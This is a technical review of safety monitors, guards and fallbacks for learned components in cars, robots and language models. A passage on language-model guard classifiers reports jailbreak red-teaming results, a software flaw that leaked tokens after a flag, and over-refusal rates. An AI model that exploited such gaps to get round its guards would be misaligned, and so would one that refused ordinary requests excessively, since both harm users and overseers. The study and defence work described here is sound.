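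Each function has its own monitor, which tracks memory and processor use, checks running programs against a list of permitted ones, and compares requests to the operating system with those from clean runs. If it finds an anomaly, a local planner resets the partition or starts a backup. Bad data from one function can make the next one look faulty, so if any function that supplies the data reports a failure, the planner waits for it to recover and repairs the receiving function only if the anomaly remains.

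*Guardauto* tests local protection with recorded drives from Japan. In one test, an attack used up the localisation function's memory after 80 seconds. In the other, the function that combines sensor data crashed. The system detected both problems and started a backup. On average, the backup sent its first message 4.64 seconds after the switch began, and a car at 50 km/h travels 64 metres in that time. Much of the delay came from a conflict in the container software. The paper assumes a switching time of 0.65 seconds for a backup already running.

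Five simulations used this assumption, with failures in up to four functions at once. The system identified the original source every time, and recovery took about 1.5 to 2.7 seconds. The overhead was small. Average delay rose from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds for position messages and changed by less than 5% for larger image messages.

Two tests are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the developers report no false-alarm rate. They also assume that the host operating system and the virtual machine manager are trustworthy, although every partition depends on them. Neither test involved a wrong answer from a learned model. A sign reader that misreads a foggy sign uses its normal amount of memory and runs only permitted programs, so *Guardauto* would raise no alarm.

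### Guard classifiers on language models

Developers of language models limit content with guard classifiers, which screen the user's prompts, the model's replies or both, and block material in forbidden categories. These classifiers do not assess whether a reply is correct, and a correct reply can be more dangerous than a wrong one, as with instructions for making a weapon.

These guards supplement a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because some prompts, known as jailbreaks, can circumvent that training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first such system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden types of content, and used a language model to generate examples of each for training two classifiers. One screens the prompt. The other reassesses the reply after every token (a word or part of a word), so the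 system can stop a harmful reply before it is complete.

In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks on a prototype, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One apparent success resulted from a flaw in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Engineers therefore have to test the software that enforces a limit as well as the classifier. The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

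An improved version of the guards was much less strict. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the guards and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The guards increased computation by 23.7%. Generated prompts are an easier test than people who can learn from each failure. In a week-long public trial, 339 people passed at least one of eight levels, and one attempt produced a universal jailbreak.

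Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed a successor that assesses each reply together with its prompt, because some harmful replies look harmless in isolation. To save computation, it screens in two stages. First, a linear probe calculates a score from a weighted sum of internal activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it. Exchanges above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The first threshold can be low because crossing it leads only to a closer check, not a refusal.

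The researchers compared four versions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Added computation (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
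| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The figure of 5.1 comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, the expected number in that many attempts would be 3.7. If the attempts were independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence that the final version is more robust than the first is suggestive but weak. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Expert testers outside the main programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

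The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, which matches the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different samples. In the direct comparison in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two-stage version without a probe refused less than the final one.

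Google DeepMind has similar probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that screen prompts for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Such prompts closely resemble legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems, so false alarms are hard to avoid. Their two-stage system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and uses a language model for scores in between. It had a lower weighted error than using the language model for every prompt, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

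### What limits miss and what they can cause

An envelope covers only hazards that someone has specified. "Too close" is easy to express in metres and seconds, but there is no comparable formula for a child about to run into the road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, in which an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard surround a learned component. They give untreated hazards as one reason to doubt a safety argument, and require a separate justification for the combination of guards.

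A permitted output can still be wrong. The following-distance rule would pass a command to accelerate towards a red light if no vehicle were ahead. A guard against weapons instructions would pass a reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A limit may therefore have very low error-detection coverage even when it works as designed. Safety Gain, which weights errors by their consequences, is a fairer measure of a limit's value, because the few errors that a well-chosen limit blocks are among the most dangerous.

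Tighter limits block more dangerous outputs but can create hazards of their own. If the engineers assume that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the minimum gap grows from 51 to 90 metres. In traffic with two-second gaps, which are 60 metres at this speed, the car would brake repeatedly, and drivers behind it might not react in time. With a language model, the harm from strict limits is mostly the loss of useful answers, and some subjects can be affected more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

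Limits that can only allow or block are poorly suited to some tasks. OpenAI argues that choosing only between answering and refusing is unsuitable for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not be. It trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy, and reports that the model is safer than an earlier one trained to refuse. OpenAI applied this approach in training, but a run-time limit can also be gradual. For example, the following-distance rule could reduce the permitted acceleration as the gap shrinks from 70 to 51 metres, which would make hard braking less frequent.

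## From alarm to safe state: how the fallback works

When a mitigation withholds or blocks a sign label, the fallback has to supply the car's speed for the next second. If that speed is wrong or arrives too late, the error can still become a failure even though the mitigation detected it.

### Responses from mild to drastic

| Response | For a doubtful sign in fog | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the last good answer | Keep to the speed limit read earlier | The answer is still valid |
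| Use a cautious default | Assume the lowest limit found on such roads | One value is safe in every likely situation |
| Consult another source | Look up the junction on a map | The source does not share the fault |
| Reduce speed or function | Slow down and stop overtaking | Errors become rarer or less harmful |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Follow the lane slowly under conventional software | The backup can manage the present situation |
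| Hand over to a person | Ask the driver to take the wheel | The driver has time to understand the scene |
| Stop | Brake to a halt or pull over | Standing still is safe there |

The order is rough, since a gentle stop in a depot is milder than a sudden handover on a motorway. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a "safety switch" that replaces an invalid output with the last good one, a fixed safe value or the output of conventional software. The paper also mentions running the model again on a different input, which for the sign reader could be the next video frame.

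How long an answer stays valid depends on what it describes. A speed limit may apply for kilometres, but the gap to the vehicle ahead changes constantly. If the gap is closing at 5 m/s, a reused measurement is wrong by half a metre after 0.1 seconds and by 10 metres after 2 seconds. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that robot commands carry a "validity lease", so that the system withholds an expired command unless a new check confirms it.

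Falling back to a cautious default works better when a component estimates a quantity than when it assigns a label. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* discusses a design for self-driving cars that replaces an estimate of tyre grip with a worst-case value when the estimate is too uncertain. Engineers have to establish the worst case independently, and the method fails if the estimate is wrong but its reported uncertainty is low. Road signs have no worst-case label, because even a car that treated every doubtful sign as a stop sign would sometimes halt on a motorway.

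The best response also depends on what raised the alarm. A self-monitoring alarm concerns conditions such as fog, which usually last and affect every answer. The system should slow down, give up some functions, switch controllers or hand over control, and continue that response until conditions improve. A self-checking alarm concerns one answer, and the next may be better, so it is often enough to reuse an earlier value, apply a cautious default or use a second source. If these alarms continue, the system should treat them as a change in conditions.

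A self-protecting limit often includes its own response. For example, the following-distance rule applies the brakes, and a clamp substitutes the largest permitted value. A guard that rejects an input supplies no replacement, so it needs a separate fallback. If a limit triggers repeatedly, the component as a whole has probably failed, and the system should stop relying on it.

### Run-time assurance and the recoverable set

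Switching to a simpler controller is the response with the most developed theory. Engineers call it run-time assurance or, in its classic form, the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which engineers cannot verify;
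- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor with a switch, which determines whose commands take effect.

The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. A backup that can brake and stay in lane is enough for a car whose advanced controller overtakes lorries and negotiates roundabouts.

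The switch must act while the backup can still keep the system safe. The states in which it can do so form the recoverable set. For a car approaching a stop line, the state consists of its distance d from the line and its speed v. If the backup brakes at a rate of b, the state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the line, it has not broken any rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A monitor that waited for a violation would therefore switch to the fallback too late.

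Bansal and colleagues require a set of states from each of which the safety layer has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. If the system starts inside the set and the switch acts in time, the system can always stay there. The monitor also has to look one step ahead, because the state changes between checks. At 20 checks a second, the car moves a metre from one check to the next, so it should switch at least a metre before the limit.

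For most real systems, no simple formula describes the recoverable set. Engineers can derive approximate switching conditions in advance, store a fixed approximation of the set, or calculate during operation whether the backup could still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents these methods as trade-offs between computing time and caution. Some systems save time by predicting a single step and starting a fuller calculation only if that prediction leaves the recoverable set. Others use a stored safe sequence of commands if the calculation takes too long. Any approximation should lie entirely inside the true set, because the backup may otherwise take over too late. An approximation that is too small makes the backup take over needlessly.

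Switching back needs a stricter condition than switching away. If the advanced controller regained control as soon as the state re-entered the set, it could immediately push the state out again, and the two controllers might alternate many times a second. A gap between the two thresholds keeps the backup in control until the system is well inside the set. The cause of the alarm must also be gone. *Physical AI* adds that a robot needs fresh observations before it resumes a plan, because it may no longer be able to complete the task even after reaching a safe state.

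In a less drastic design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer checks each action proposed by the advanced controller's learned software. If the action breaks a constraint, the safety layer sends that constraint to the learned software, which calculates a new action. The backup takes over only if the new action also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check never passes an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the safety software operates within its stated limits. The proof compares actions at a single moment, so designers must separately ensure that there is time to recalculate.

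### The time budget for a stop sign

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can first read a stop sign when it is 60 metres from the line. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 metres, which leaves 26.7 metres, or 1.33 seconds, for detecting the problem and switching. In general, if the sign is readable from a distance D, the time available is

t = (D − v²/(2b)) / v.

At 20 frames a second, a monitor that needs a window of 10 frames takes 0.5 seconds, which is soon enough for the car to stop before the line. A window of 30 frames takes 1.5 seconds, which is too long. The car would travel 30 metres before it began to brake, cross the line at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) and stop 3.3 metres beyond it.

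Switching to the backup also uses part of the budget. Guardauto assumes 0.65 seconds for a backup that is already running. Adding the 10-frame window brings the total to 1.15 seconds, which leaves 0.18 seconds for the brakes to respond. Starting a backup took 4.64 seconds on average in Guardauto's measurements, and in that time the car would travel 93 metres, well past the junction.

The conditions that trigger an alarm can also shorten the time available to respond:

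| Conditions | Speed | Sign readable from | Braking rate | Braking distance | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 20 m/s | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 1.33 s |
| Fog | 20 m/s | 40 m | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 0.33 s |
| Fog, slower car | 15 m/s | 40 m | 6 m/s² | 18.8 m | 1.42 s |
| Wet road | 20 m/s | 60 m | 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | none |
| Wet road, slower car | 15 m/s | 60 m | 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 1.50 s |

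In fog, even the 10-frame window is too long at 20 m/s, but slowing to 15 m/s restores the lost time. Self-monitoring has an advantage here because a fog detector can slow the car long before any road sign appears, while a self-check has to wait for a label.

### Nesti's pendulum and rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system built on a single computer. A hypervisor, which divides one machine into isolated virtual ones, creates two domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and a neural network, and the researchers assume that it may give wrong answers, run late or come under an attacker's control. The "safe" domain contains the monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors, so the network's commands can reach the motors only through it.

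Their first test system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor turns to keep the pole upright. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The backup is a standard linear controller, and the researchers approximated its recoverable set by an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1.

The matrix P is chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible within the true set. The value of xᵀPx is an index of instability, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the limit. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, an index of 0.1 corresponds to a deviation about a third of the way from balance to the limit.

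The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks whether the network's commands are arriving on time. New commands go to the motor every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe domain through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest command only just met its deadline. The researchers give no separate figure for the switching delay, but these periods suggest it is a few milliseconds.

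When the researchers pushed the pole, the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pole close to balance, and the network then resumed control.

The demonstration is convincing, but the safety guarantee is incomplete. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should test the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. They left this out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious approximation, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. To check the ellipsoid, they ran simulations starting from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered every time, but testing a sample of points can't prove that it always would.

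The second system was a small rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. Its monitor compares distances measured by a lidar, a laser range sensor, with the limits of three zones. The safe controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The lidar supplies new data every 100 milliseconds, and in that time the rover can travel 30 centimetres at its top speed of about 3 m/s.

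The researchers tested the rover in three ways:

- They sent it towards a wall at close to top speed to find out whether the zones left enough room to brake, and judged the margin sufficient.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the zones repeatedly reduced its speed, but it completed the course without a safety stop.

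Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they don't report how many runs they made. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in such a narrow corridor. They justify the small zones by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, so their argument doesn't cover the attack run, though the rover survived it. Three of the researchers declare financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

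### Rail, road and aviation

Railways have the simplest fallback, a stop, and can also tolerate a slower check. Suppose a train travels at 40 m/s and brakes at 0.8 m/s². It needs 1,000 metres to stop, so a detection delay of 1.5 seconds adds 60 metres, or 6%. The same delay used up half of the 60 metres available to the car. The train does need signals that warn it more than a kilometre ahead, whereas a car often has to rely on its camera alone.

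The right response for a car depends on where it is. It can stop immediately in an empty car park, but in the middle lane of a motorway it may first have to change lanes, which requires working perception. A car therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to choose among them.

An aircraft needs a backup that can keep it flying. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* examines how to divide the work of showing that the system is safe between the complex function, its monitor and the backup. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If the monitor and backup meet level A, under current practice the complex function need only meet level C. For a learned component, however, it's unclear whether engineers can achieve even level C, or show that the monitor detects every dangerous failure in all operating conditions. They have a better chance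 of showing that a failed component cannot disable the monitor, because they can isolate the two.

How good the backup must be depends partly on how often it has to take over. If it rarely does, a "limp home" capability may be enough, but if the learned component fails often, the aircraft will spend much of its time under the weaker controller.

Automotive and aviation engineers also disagree about safety margins. Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed accepting more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky, because a car that always assumes the worst case is too slow to be useful. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* objects that this violates the aircraft design principle of keeping margins in reserve for unforeseen conditions. The objection is reasonable, since the judgement that a situation is low-risk may itself depend on learned perception. But always assuming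 the worst case would often require a car to drive as if the road were icy, which is impractical.

### Handing over to a person

Ashmore and colleagues point out that a person could replace the monitor or the backup. In the example of the foggy stop sign, 1.33 seconds is very little time for a driver who has been looking elsewhere to start braking. If the driver begins to brake 2 seconds after the sign becomes readable, the car is 20 metres from the line when braking starts and crosses it at 12.6 m/s (about 45 km/h).

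*Physical AI* therefore calls for a limit on the handover delay and, if the delay could exceed the remaining safety margin, a safe way to wait. A car that detects fog well before a junction could brake gently at 2 m/s² while it asks the driver to take over. If nobody responded, it would stop from 20 m/s after 10 seconds and 100 metres, so safety wouldn't depend on the driver.

Handover works better when the system can wait. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help when a robot meets an unfamiliar situation or seems likely to fail at its task. Ten people each supervised simulated peg-inserting robots while playing a card memory game. Compared with the next-best methods, the robots completed more of their work, and the people did better at the game and had to intervene less. Control returned to the robot only when its proposed action agreed with the person's and the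 estimated risk had fallen below a second threshold, much as in the pendulum's switching rule. The peg task could wait until the supervisor was free, so the result is little evidence about handover in cars. The method also estimates the risk of failing the task, not the risk of injuring someone.

KnowNo, another method in *Physical AI*, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. If the prediction set contains one possible action, the robot performs it. If it contains several, the robot asks a person to choose. The guarantee covers how often the set contains a suitable action, but not the person's choice or the physical safety of carrying out the action.

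### When the fallback is unsafe

A fallback reduces risk only if the new state is safer than the old one. Suppose the car responds to fog by stopping in its lane while a second car approaches from behind at 20 m/s, and its driver can see 45 metres ahead. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at 10 m/s (36 km/h), yet an error count would record the stop as a successful detection.

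The way a machine stops matters because cutting power to a robot arm may drop its load, and a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Physical AI* describes the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop.

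The backup may also depend on the sensor that caused the alarm. Fog that prevents the camera from reading signs may also hide the lane markings that a slow lane-following backup needs. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network, the monitor and the safe controller all depend on the same lidar. If the lidar overestimated the distance to a wall, isolating the two domains would not help. The researchers recommend adding a separate detector for sensor faults.

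An independent sensor for the monitor would reduce this risk, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* considers such a design. It also cites the objection that the main system will have better perception than its monitor, so the monitor should use the same inputs to build its own model of the surroundings. But better perception doesn't help when a fault in the shared input misleads both. Delseny and colleagues also point out that engineers usually choose machine learning for tasks at which conventional software does worse. A fully equivalent conventional backup is therefore unlikely to exist.

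Bansal and colleagues build on a narrower solution called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer runs a conventional algorithm on lidar data and is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, the system is certain to detect an obstacle 1.5 metres high from 60 metres away, but one 0.5 metres high only from 10 metres. To be sure of stopping for the smaller one at 6 m/s², the car must drive no faster than 11 m/s, even before any allowance for reaction time. The guarantee thus sets a speed limit.

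The only override in Perception Simplex is a full stop, which makes the car over-cautious. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce this by letting the safety layer use lane positions from a learned component, although safety standards normally prohibit this. They argue that it is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs. They count the two as independent even when both use the same sensor data, so fog could still affect both.

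Perception Simplex also detects obstacles without identifying them. It could stop the car for a lorry at the junction, but it can't correct a misread stop sign. A map can supply a sign that the car missed or misread, unless it is a temporary one that a road crew put up that morning.

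## Whether a component can be trusted to judge itself

A fallback acts only after a check triggers it, so it is useless against errors that the check misses. The case against letting a component judge itself is that a check helps only if it works on inputs where the component fails, and that a built-in check often shares the component's training data, sensors and hardware. If both are true, the coverage that engineers measure in tests may not hold where it is most needed.

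### Errors and misses on the same inputs

A wrong answer gets through when the component errs and the check misses the error:

residual error = P(component errs) × P(check misses, given that error)

The second factor is 1 minus the error-detection coverage. Engineers can measure it only on inputs that the component gets wrong, and the result is an average over the errors in that sample.

Suppose the sign reader misreads 500 of 10,000 signs, 400 in clear weather and 100 in fog. Its check misses 10% of the errors in clear weather and 60% of those in fog. Then a foggier season doubles the errors in fog, and everything else stays the same:

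| Weather | Share missed | Errors in the test | Missed | Errors in the foggy season | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 400 | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| Fog | 60% | 100 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| Total | | 500 | 100 (20%) | 600 | 160 (27%) |

The check has not changed, but it now misses 27% of the component's errors instead of 20%. Because the component also makes 20% more errors, the residual error rises by 60%. An engineer who applied the old miss rate to the new errors would expect 120 misses and get 160.

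A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two parts of a system fail together. Ignoring such failures makes redundancy look more effective than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two cameras whose detectors each find 85% of vehicles. Multiplying their 15% miss rates gives an estimate that both miss about 2% of vehicles, but they warn that the true rate depends on weather, time of day and speed. Suppose a tenth of the vehicles appear in fog, and each detector misses 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Each still misses 15% overall. Even if the detectors fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 4.5% of vehicles, about twice the estimate, and four fifths of these are in fog.

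The first premise is therefore true to a degree. A weakness that a check shares with the component makes the check less useful but not worthless, because a check that misses 60% of the errors in fog still catches the other 40%.

### What a check shares with its component

The question is easiest to answer for hardware faults. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) studies doer/checker designs, in which one component performs a task and another checks its outputs for implausible values. If both run on the same processor core, a physical fault in that core can disable both, so the checker protects only against systematic faults such as software bugs. Running the checker on a separate core removes this problem. Stricter designs put it on a separate circuit card, because cores on the same card share a power supply and a clock. Wherever the checker runs, it does not protect against a design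 mistake that recurs in every version of the software.

Shared training data is harder to deal with. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to output a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, alongside its prediction P. During training, the algorithm scores the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. Lowering c moves the mixture towards T but adds a penalty, so the network learns to lower c when P is likely to be wrong. For example, if P gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, a c of 0.5 raises the scored value to 0.6.

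The network learns c and its labels from the same images, so a gap in those images can affect both. Bloomfield and colleagues think such a value can help detect unfamiliar conditions but doubt it is diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. They also note that any change to the model requires a new threshold for c. One alternative changes the input features that most influence an answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. This works with any model, even after an update, but an unfamiliar image can produce a wrong answer that stays the same every time.

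The second premise is usually true of built-in checks, but a check and a component that share a cause of failure do not always fail together. SelfChecker used the same network, images and training data as the classifier it checked, and still caught about 60% of the wrong answers. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that some causes have more visible effects than others. Rain may make several sensors err in inconsistent ways, which comparing their outputs is likely to reveal. If the training data lacked a type of object, the sensors may all miss it every time.

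### How a better driver weakened a monitor

The mix of errors can also shift because the component improves. Suppose retraining cuts the sign reader's errors in clear weather from 400 to 100 but raises those in fog from 100 to 170. It now makes 270 errors instead of 500, but the check misses 112 of them, 10 in clear weather and 102 in fog, up from 100 before retraining.

This can happen even to a monitor with its own sensor and conventional software. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated it with a simulated car. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the car through a town in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Only the monitor used a lidar. It compared successive measurements to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to one.

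The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios combined 150 starting points, four random seeds and four levels of traffic. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

They then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor instead of driving the routes again, because a false alarm on a new drive could have slowed the car so that it never met the original hazard. For the same reason, early alerts in the replay counted as false alarms but did not brake the car. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and its coverage was the share of crashes it prevented.

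| Version | Default traffic: crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
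| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The complete car was less safe with C5 than with C2 at all four traffic levels. The network's own crash rate in default traffic was 42% lower with C5, but the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, and the complete car crashed slightly more often. With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

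Terrosi and colleagues also calculated the crash rate an engineer would have predicted for C5 from the coverage measured with C2. The prediction, averaged over the traffic levels, was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the observed rate was 0.174. They attribute the difference to C5 having learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor could prevent, so that a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor. They don't break the crashes down by type, which would have tested this explanation directly.

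Each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes, so the 4% difference between C2 and C5 in default traffic could be due to chance, but the fall in coverage is probably too large for that. Training still did more good than harm, since the complete car crashed less often with C5 than with C1 at every traffic level. The study followed one network through one course of training, and even the best version on its own crashed about every three and a half kilometres in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. Because the replay method prevented false alarms from causing crashes, the monitor could only help, and a real one might do worse.

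### When further learning is harmless

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) are less concerned about changes to a learned component. They write that with a suitable architecture around it, "it doesn't really matter whether the AI continues to improve or not". In one of their examples, engineers add a learned controller and a Simplex-style monitor to an industrial plant that already has conventional control software and a separate, verified safety function. The old software becomes the backup. The plant stays as safe as before if the engineers can show that neither addition interferes with the safety function.

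This view is compatible with Terrosi and colleagues' result if the safety function works in every state that the learned controller can produce, because the miss rate is then zero for every kind of error and a change in the mix has no effect. For collision avoidance in cars, Winther and Fredriksen suggest lidar or radar with simple rules. Terrosi and colleagues built roughly that, and their monitor missed between 24% and 43% of the crashes in default traffic. A production system would presumably do much better than a research prototype, but its coverage would still depend on the controller's mix of errors unless it missed nothing.

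### Separate checkers and their limits

Separation is still the main remedy for common-cause failure, and each form of it removes different causes:

| Separation | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another processor core | Physical fault in one core | Power supply and clock |
| Another circuit card | Power supply and clock | Mistakes learned from the same data |
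| Different training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one collection | A blurred image from the same camera |
| Different type of sensor | Failure of one sensor | Conditions that impair both, such as fog |
| Conventional software | Learned mistakes | Wrong assumptions about the road or the brakes |

A simple checker is also easier to verify. Industrial standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (the strictest), much as aviation uses levels E to A. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite Koopman and Wagner on how a high-SIL checker lets a low-SIL doer perform a high-SIL function. This can save a lot of money, since experts have estimated that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double development costs.

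In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend placing as little trust as possible in learned components and surrounding each one with simpler guards. But they acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. They therefore propose giving any guard that uses learned perception a simpler or different guard of its own, with conventionally engineered software as the last layer. This limits the trust placed in any one layer, but the conventional layer may have to be quite restrictive if it can't perceive much.

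Sensors can also check each other through a shared model of the surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a scheme in which the system predicts each sensor's next reading and compares it with the actual one. If one sensor disagrees with its prediction, that sensor is probably at fault. If all the front cameras disagree, the sun may be dazzling them, and if most sensors disagree, something unexpected has probably happened on the road. With five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time, a majority would be right 99.1% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the sensors being independent, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence of independence or at least a limit on the dependence.

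### What a built-in check can detect

An outside monitor also misses some errors. Terrosi and colleagues used a network that turned sensor data into driving commands in a single step, so it had no separate perception or planning modules to monitor. Their monitor could react only to dangerous movements of the car. Like Perception Simplex, it could not have corrected a misread stop sign.

The best evidence of such an error may be inside the network. In Tan and colleagues' language-model tests, small networks that read the model's internal values detected consistent mistakes much better than a comparison of repeated answers did. A built-in check can also withhold a wrong label as soon as the network produces it. A monitor of the car's movements can react only after the label has affected them, and by then the car may have used up much of its braking distance.

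The two kinds of check are more useful together if the outside one covers the conditions in which the built-in one is weak. Suppose engineers add a separate fog sensor that makes the car stop relying on the sign reader in 90% of foggy cases, whether or not the built-in check raises an alarm. Of the 60 errors that the built-in check missed in fog, about 6 remain. The total number of missed errors falls from 100 to 46, or 9% of the 500 errors. If the errors in fog double, the total rises only to 52, still 9% of the 600 errors. The fog sensor does not read road signs, but it makes the coverage almost independent of the weather.

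### Supervision and independence in the standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It describes three architectures, which engineers can use separately or together:

- a monitor that switches to a conventional backup when it detects a problem;
- a supervision function that keeps the component within safe limits;
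- several learned models whose outputs the system combines or puts to a vote.

TR 5469 allows a monitor to itself use AI, but the justification must then consider how independent the monitor is of the main system. It permits the use of internal activations and confidence scores, but warns that errors can be made with high confidence. It also warns that simple limits can restrict a component so much that it just imitates the limiter.

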